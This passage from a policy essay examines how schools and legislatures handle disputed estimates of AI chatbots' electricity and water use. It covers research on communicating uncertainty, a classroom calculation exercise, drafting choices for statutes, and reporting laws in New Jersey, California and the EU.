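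Hand has argued, about religion, that schools have a duty to teach pupils about a claim if it has enough support to deserve serious thought, would matter in people's lives, and takes special knowledge to assess. The extinction claim seems to meet all three conditions. On Hand's view, schools should therefore teach about it because it is open and important, and a school that avoided it for being controversial would be failing its pupils.

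### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Teachers and legislators may fear that pupils who hear a range along with a number will stop trusting the number and whoever gave it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on this question with 5,780 people. In one, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Some also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and others also read that the figure could be "somewhat higher or lower".

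On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 for the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal warning. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. The table shows the combined results of the four online experiments as effect sizes, the measure used for D.A.R.E.

| What readers saw | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
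| Estimate with a numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Estimate with a verbal warning | −0.55 | −0.21 |

In another experiment, van der Bles and colleagues gave readers an estimate of 116,000 with a range from 17,000 to 215,000, almost as wide in proportion as the gap between 1 ml and 15 ml. Trust did not fall significantly when readers saw both the estimate and the range, but it fell when they saw only the range. Adding the word "estimated" did not make readers think the number was less certain. The lack of a range in the American electricity industry's press release may therefore have misled readers more than the removal of "estimated" from the tenfold ratio.

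The researchers repeated the test with 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article on unemployment in October 2019. Giving a range made the figure seem slightly less certain but did not measurably reduce trust in it or in the statisticians. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar test during the pandemic with 10,519 people in several countries. A numerical range slightly lowered trust in Covid-19 figures but did not affect trust in their source.

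All this evidence comes from people reading short news-style texts. The effect could differ in a classroom, where pupils hear from the same teacher for a year and sit examinations in which giving a range may seem evasive. Still, a teacher has good reason to say "about 1 ml, though one researcher estimates 15" rather than "nobody really knows".

### A lesson on the estimates themselves

Pupils of about 14 can work out a chatbot's water use in one lesson and learn from it why estimates differ. The teacher writes three dated figures on the board: a typical text request to Google's Gemini used 0.24 Wh in May 2025; Google's cooling consumed about 1.1 litres of water per kWh of that total; and generating an average American kWh consumes about 3.1 litres. Half the class counts only the water used at the data centre:

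*0.00024 kWh × 1.1 litres per kWh = 0.00026 litres, or 0.26 ml*

The other half adds the power plants:

*0.00024 kWh × (1.1 + 3.1) litres per kWh = 0.0010 litres, or 1.0 ml*

The two halves then compare results and find that both are right. A 500 ml bottle covers about 1,900 requests by the first calculation and about 500 by the second. The pupils have to explain the fourfold gap in writing without saying that anyone made a mistake, since the groups differed only in what they counted.

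Next the teacher gives pupils the *Post*'s figure of 519 ml for one email and asks whether the water used by power plants could explain the gap between that figure and their own answer. It can't, because including that water only multiplies their answer by four. Pupils who divide 519 ml by the *Post*'s 3.7 litres per kWh will find that most of the gap comes from its electricity figure, and can discuss whether anyone measured it.

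The teacher should mark units and arithmetic as right or wrong, and mark down a pupil who gives a figure without saying what it counts. Whether a fair total for water use should include the water that evaporates from reservoirs is open, so a pupil who argues well for either answer can earn full marks. For homework, pupils can ask the same questions about an hour of television, so that they don't treat the chatbot as a special case.

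Ithaka S+R suggests a similar exercise in its draft framework for universities, released for comment on 31 August 2026. Students try online calculators of AI's carbon footprint and identify what each one counts and leaves out. The exercise would have been especially useful with the 2024 version of EcoLogits, which gave very high figures for GPT-4. According to the draft's introduction, users should assume that its content "may need to be adapted" as knowledge grows. A teacher can do the same by dating the figures on the board and replacing them each year.

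Parts of the draft are less open than that. One exercise asks students to write to community leaders with "an informed opinion" about data centres, so they may support or oppose one. But another asks them to send their university's leaders recommendations that "prioritize mitigating environmental impacts alongside technological advancement". That wording settles in advance how much weight the environment should have, a value judgement on which reasonable people differ. Ithaka S+R could instead ask students for a recommendation and their reasons for it.

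## Wording a law so that its facts can be corrected

A teacher can date the figures in a lesson and replace them the following year, but legislators can't revise a statute that easily. They have to decide whether to write one while the measurements are still changing and, if they do, which parts should be hard to change.

### Acting now or waiting

People who want immediate laws on AI in schools argue that pupils already use chatbots, that delay leaves them without guidance, and that a legislature can amend a law that proves wrong. The first point is hard to dispute, since students in the ten-year tutoring study changed how they worked after ChatGPT's release. That is a reason to teach pupils how to question a chatbot's answers, but not to teach them a particular figure for its electricity use.

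California's experience suggests that delaying a disclosure law has drawbacks. *Newsom already said no to data centers disclosing water use once* (Becker, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom vetoed Assemblymember Diane Papan's 2025 bill on data centres' water use because he was "reluctant to impose rigid reporting requirements" without understanding their effects. Papan brought back an almost identical bill, which Newsom signed on 21 September 2026 with six other data centre laws (Maxwell, *Newsom Signs Seven New Laws Regulating Data Centers Amid Statewide Backlash*, 2026). The state lost a year of water records with little change to the bill, and public opinion seems to have changed more in that year than the evidence did.

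The state also tried to study electricity costs before regulating them. A 2025 law, SB 57, gave the utility regulator until 1 January 2027 to report on data centres, and legislators removed stronger protections for other customers before passing it, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Takes a Study-First Approach to Data Center Regulation* (2026). CalMatters' *Big Tech blocks California data center rules, leaving only a study requirement* quotes a lawyer for a ratepayers' group who called the law "toothless" because the regulator could already investigate the subject. The legislature did not wait for the results. Three of the laws that Newsom signed in September, three months before the study was due, require the regulator to make data centres pay for their grid connections and upgrades.

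Legislators can amend a law, but they seldom do so quickly. Congress took 18 years to remove the figure of 43 million disabled Americans from the Americans with Disabilities Act. Changing a bill before it passes is much easier.

People who would rather wait argue that a statute outlasts the evidence behind it, makes errors look official and is rarely revised. The first point is strong for AI's electricity use, because Google's figure fell 33-fold in a year and many legislatures need that long to pass one amendment. The second point is plausible but less certain. Journalists treated the 3 Wh figure as more reliable once they could credit it to an institution, but few people read statutes, and a number in an industry report may well reach more people.

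All three arguments are good reasons to keep a disputed number out of a law. They are much weaker reasons to have no law, because a duty to measure electricity use still makes sense even if the measured amount changes. Whether to act or wait therefore depends largely on whether the law needs to state the disputed fact.

### Dates, sources and ranges

The simplest way to protect a figure is to give its date and source. "In 2023, de Vries estimated 3 Wh" stays true whatever later researchers find, because it describes an estimate, not actual electricity use. The sponsors of the U.S. Senate bill credit the Department of Energy with the finding that demand tripled "in the last decade" but give no year, so someone who reads the law in 2032 would count back from the wrong date. In another finding, they state without a source that prices will rise by 25 per cent "in certain places over the next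 five years".

Putting a date on a figure doesn't help when people quote it without the date, as many did with the bottle of water. It also doesn't stop a judge from relying on the figure, as Justice O'Connor did with the 43 million.

A range allows for some uncertainty, but it describes one system at one time. If a legislature had adopted Li and colleagues' full range in 2023, 10 to 50 ml of water per response, its finding would have excluded both Google's later figure of 0.26 ml and the estimate of roughly 1 ml that includes water used by power plants.

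A range or a single figure also needs a system boundary, and choosing a different one can change the result greatly. For example, the introduced version of Papan's second bill, California's AB 2619, defines "indirect" water use as water *withdrawn* to generate a data centre's electricity (reproduced in Caltech's *State Legislative Proposals on Reporting on the Water Use of Data Centers*, 2026). A data centre that draws 10 megawatts all year uses 87.6 million kWh. At average American rates, power plants withdraw about 1 billion gallons to generate that much electricity but consume only about 72 million. Both figures are correct, but a newspaper that printed the larger one without the word "withdrawn" would badly mislead its readers.

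### Agencies, outside standards and accuracy clauses

A legislature can leave the facts to an agency, which can revise them without a new act, but the agency may do nothing. The U.S. Senate bill tells the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write the rules for measuring data centres' impacts, but sets no deadline for finishing them and no schedule for revising them. Delegation also gives power to whoever advises the agency, which was the problem with Hawaii's proposed industry council.

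A drafter can instead name a technical standard. Washington State's HB 2515, in Caltech's copy of the bill, would require companies to report water efficiency under "ISO/IEC 30134-9:2022 or equivalent international standards". ISO is the International Organization for Standardization, and 2022 is the year of the edition. If the law names a fixed edition, companies know exactly what to do, but the law keeps requiring the old method after engineers have replaced it. Naming "the latest version" avoids that problem but lets a private body change what the law requires without a vote by legislators. Courts in some American states treat that as an unlawful transfer of legislative power. Adding "or equivalent" is a compromise, though a company and a regulator may disagree about what is equivalent.

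Legislators sometimes freeze a standard on purpose. AB 2619, as introduced, referred to the federal Energy Star efficiency programme "as of January 1, 2025". That was 19 days before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, so the drafters probably wanted to keep the programme's advice as it stood before his administration could change it.

Writing a definition from scratch can go worse than either option. The introduced version of another California bill, AB 1577, in Caltech's copy, defines water usage effectiveness as a data centre's total water use divided by the water its computing equipment uses. The usual measure divides litres of water by the electricity the equipment uses. Computers use hardly any water, so the bill's ratio would have been close to meaningless. Legislators later dropped the water provisions.

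An accuracy standard, like the "medically accurate" clauses in sex-education laws, would not have helped much either, because international bodies' figures differed widely. A teacher who relied on the International Energy Agency in 2024 and never checked for a newer figure could have defended its figure of 2.9 Wh for years.

### Whether anyone carries out reviews and sunsets

A review clause requires somebody to revise a text at stated intervals. A sunset clause ends a law, or part of it, on a set date unless the legislature or an agency renews it. Both depend on people doing the work later, and results have been mixed.

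Since 1980, American federal agencies have had to review, within ten years, rules that significantly affect many small businesses. Congress's auditors reported in 1999 that agencies disagreed about which rules this duty covered. The two-yearly reviews of drug education had a similar weakness, because school districts could rely on their own impressions. Both duties left those who had to carry them out to decide what counted as a review. By contrast, the Energy Act of 2020 gave the Department of Energy four years to update a specific study of data centres' electricity use, and Berkeley Lab published the update in December 2024, just before the deadline.

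Sunset clauses have a similar history. Thirty-six American states adopted sunset laws for their agencies between 1976 and 1981, and about a dozen had repealed or suspended them by 1990, partly because the reviews took so much time. Even when a sunset forces a decision, legislators may ignore the evidence. Funding for the abstinence programme lapsed in 2009, two years after the randomised trial's disappointing results, and Congress restored it in 2010 with the same definition.

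The time between updates also matters. North Carolina's two-year update cycle for AI lessons is quick for school law, while Colorado's SB 26-102 would have required the state to revise its model rules for data centres every five years. Google's estimate could become useless long before either update.

New Jersey requires each data centre to report its water and energy use for three years from its first submission, after which the state's utility board decides whether to make the duty permanent (McKillop and McGowan, 2026, *New Jersey Enacts Water and Energy Reporting Requirements for Data Centers*). A data centre that first reports in November 2026 could therefore stop in late 2029, while one that opens in 2028 would continue into 2031. If the board does nothing, the oldest facilities will drop out of the records first, and the state's total use will appear to fall. A legislature would do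 better to put an expiry date on a doubtful finding than on the reporting that could correct it.

### Requiring measurement

A law can also require companies to measure something without stating what the answer will be. In *Bay Area lawmakers push data center transparency, send bills to Newsom*, Liou (2026) quotes Papan as saying, "You cannot manage what you cannot measure." Such a law doesn't need a correct figure in its text, but it does need a good choice of what to measure, a common method and somebody to check the results.

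#### The U.S. Senate bill

Markey's bill would give the EPA a year to publish a study of AI's effects on the environment and energy, from mining raw materials to electronic waste, with forecasts for two, five and ten years ahead. The agency would have to hold hearings in each of its regions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would convene a consortium to work out how to measure those effects, with equal numbers of members from each group, including Indian Tribes, local governments, universities, civil society and industry. Companies that run AI data centres above 50 megawatts would then report every year.

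The EPA's rules would cover total electricity use, water use and "carbon intensity per task". The last is the closest any of these American measures comes to a per-query figure, but the bill does not define "task", and carbon emissions depend on the local grid as well as the AI system. A building's operator may also rent its servers to an AI company and not know how many questions the servers answer.

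The agency would publish the reports online but leave out trade secrets, and companies could try to claim that many of the most useful numbers are trade secrets. It could fine only companies that had filed nothing six months after the deadline. A company that filed a poor report would face "corrective action" but no fine. Congress Docket's *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) lists a separate Senate bill with reporting duties, introduced in March. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

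#### State reporting laws

States have moved faster. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Data Centers and Their Energy Use* counted more than 190 state bills on data centres in the first eleven months of 2025. About 40 would have required disclosure to the authorities, and only about a dozen of those would also have required disclosure to the public. At least three disclosure bills became law. Drafters defined data centres and set thresholds in many different ways, so it is hard to combine figures from different states.

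In 2026 New Jersey, California and Pennsylvania passed laws that require reporting. Pennsylvania's requirement covers energy and water and is in the budget that Governor Josh Shapiro signed in July, which left out tougher standards, according to *Pennsylvania budget demands details on data centers* (Aton, 2026). A Massachusetts bill, described in BillTrack50's *Reducing emissions from artificial intelligence* (2025), would have required AI companies themselves to report each year, with penalties of up to $20,000, and ordered an 18-month study. In March 2026 legislators put the bill into a study order, which usually ends a bill's chances for the session.

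California's AB 222 shows how a disclosure duty can shrink. In its January 2025 form, the bill would have made developers publish the energy used to train their AI models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy's *AB 222* (2025). By July, its reporting duty covered only power usage effectiveness (PUE), according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 222* (2025). That ratio shows how much electricity goes to cooling and other overheads, but not the building's total use or what its servers do. The bill then stalled.

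Its successor, AB 1577, passed in 2026 with a broader list of items. According to BillTrack50's *CA AB1577* (2026), legislators raised its threshold from 500 kilowatts to 10 megawatts and removed water, which AB 2619 covers separately. CalMatters' *AB 1577* (2026) records that the state will publish the data only in anonymised totals. Residents therefore won't be able to look up the data centre in their own town, although local officials will see its expected energy use when it applies for a permit.

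New Jersey's reports should be more useful, because they cover individual facilities, including their peak daily water use. McKillop and McGowan write that the utility board must post each report within 30 days and may keep only the efficiency data of subsidised data centres confidential. *Data centers must report water, energy use under new law* (Nieto-Munoz, 2026) reports that the board will publish summaries and that the law limits what else the public can see. The two accounts may describe the same confidentiality clause. Environmental campaigners complain that nobody will independently audit the numbers.

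| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who reports | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey S3379/A4096 | In force; first reports due by 27 November | Nearly every data centre | Facility reports, due online within 30 days of receipt |
| California AB 1577 | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 | Data centres of 10 megawatts or more | Anonymised totals each year |
| California AB 2619 | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 | Operators seeking or renewing a business licence or permit | Whatever local authorities release |
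| EU AI Act, energy documentation | Enforceable since 2 August | Developers of general-purpose AI models | No right to see it |
| U.S. Senate bill | Not law | Data centres above 50 megawatts | Reports online, without trade secrets |

The state laws will help a county assess its water supply, but none of them requires a company to count the questions its servers answer, so they can't settle whether a chatbot answer uses 1 ml or 15 ml.

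#### The EU's energy documentation

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, who have the relevant data, to keep technical documentation that includes the models' energy consumption. They must give this documentation to regulators on request. Developers who don't know the energy consumption can base the figure on the computing resources they used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

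The duty mainly covers the energy used to develop a model. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024) describes how negotiators weakened the environmental provisions, particularly on the energy that models use to answer requests, which is needed to calculate a per-query figure.

The next weakening came from the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter* (2025), part of a voluntary code of practice meant to help companies comply. The chapter supplies a form for the documentation. According to the Green Software Foundation, the code exempts a company that lacks "critical information" from its supplier of computing or hardware. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the EU's Ombudsman that this contradicts the act, as Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*. The complaint is persuasive because the act already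 allows an estimate from computing resources when the energy is unknown, and a company without supplier data should usually be able to make one.

The Commission replied that it could only judge the code as a whole (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). On 8 October 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the act's aims on energy data, though she has no power to compel it (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

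The Commission's enforcement powers over these developers began on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). It can now fine companies that break the rules up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But the method for measuring energy use is still unfinished. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* describes a study that will feed into a common framework and perhaps an energy label. Until the framework exists, two companies could both comply while reporting figures that can't be compared.

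The EU already has a database that collects and publishes energy and water data for data centres, according to the European Commission (2025). As with the American state laws, the figures are for buildings, not for each question people ask an AI.

### One sentence, redrafted four ways

Suppose a legislature had passed a law at the end of 2023 requiring schools to teach that "a chatbot query uses ten times the electricity of a web search and a bottle of water". The electricity claim matched the best-known estimate at the time, but the water claim was already at least ten times Li and colleagues' figure. Within two years researchers had published far lower estimates for both, but schools would have had to keep teaching the old figures until the legislature amended the law.

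**As a dated finding:** *"In 2023, de Vries estimated that a chatbot request used about 3 Wh of electricity, ten times Google's 2009 figure for a search. In the same year, Li and others estimated that the GPT-3 model consumed 500 ml of water, including water used by power plants, for 10 to 50 responses."*

All of this would still be accurate in 2026. But it would be little help to anyone who wanted to know what a chatbot uses today, and a journalist could quickly shorten it to the original sentence. It would also create no duty, so a school could ignore it.

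**As a topic requirement:** *"Schools shall teach pupils about the electricity and water that AI systems use."*

In 2025, a school could legally have replaced the 3 Wh figure with 0.3 Wh or kept the old handout. An inspector can easily check that a lesson took place but has no grounds under this wording to object to a bad one.

**As a skill requirement:** *"Pupils shall be able to compare two published estimates of an AI system's electricity or water use, identify what each one counts, and explain why they differ."*

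Teachers would have had little material at first, though Li and colleagues' figures for Texas and Washington State would have made a good exercise even in 2023. The lesson would have improved as more estimates appeared, and teachers could have used the disputes of 2024 and 2025 without any change to the law. Examiners can test the skill, but that takes trained teachers and careful marking. Legislators would also have to give up their message, because a pupil could meet the requirement and still conclude that chatbots use very little water.

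**As a reporting duty:** *"Companies whose chatbots have over a million monthly users in this state shall publish, every six months, the mean and median electricity and water consumption per user request, with on-site and off-site water shown separately, by a method that the energy agency sets and reviews each year."*

This version would probably have started slowly. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and the Commission was still consulting on a method in the spring of 2026. On a similar timetable, a law from late 2023 would have produced no comparable figures until the second half of 2025, about when Google voluntarily published its own median. After that, it would have provided the information companies left out, including mean values, off-site water use and a definition of OpenAI's "average query".

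The unit would have become outdated even if the numbers stayed current. In 2023 a "user request" usually meant one question and one answer, but one of Hausfather's prompts to a coding agent set off about twelve model calls. An average of the two kinds of request would not describe either accurately, so the agency would need the power to add categories such as agents, long documents and video. The duty is also the hardest of the four to enforce, because companies would claim trade secrets and the agency would need engineers who could audit their meters. Pupils would learn from it only if schools used the results, so a legislature could put it in the same act as the skill requirement, which would give pupils new figures to compare twice a year.
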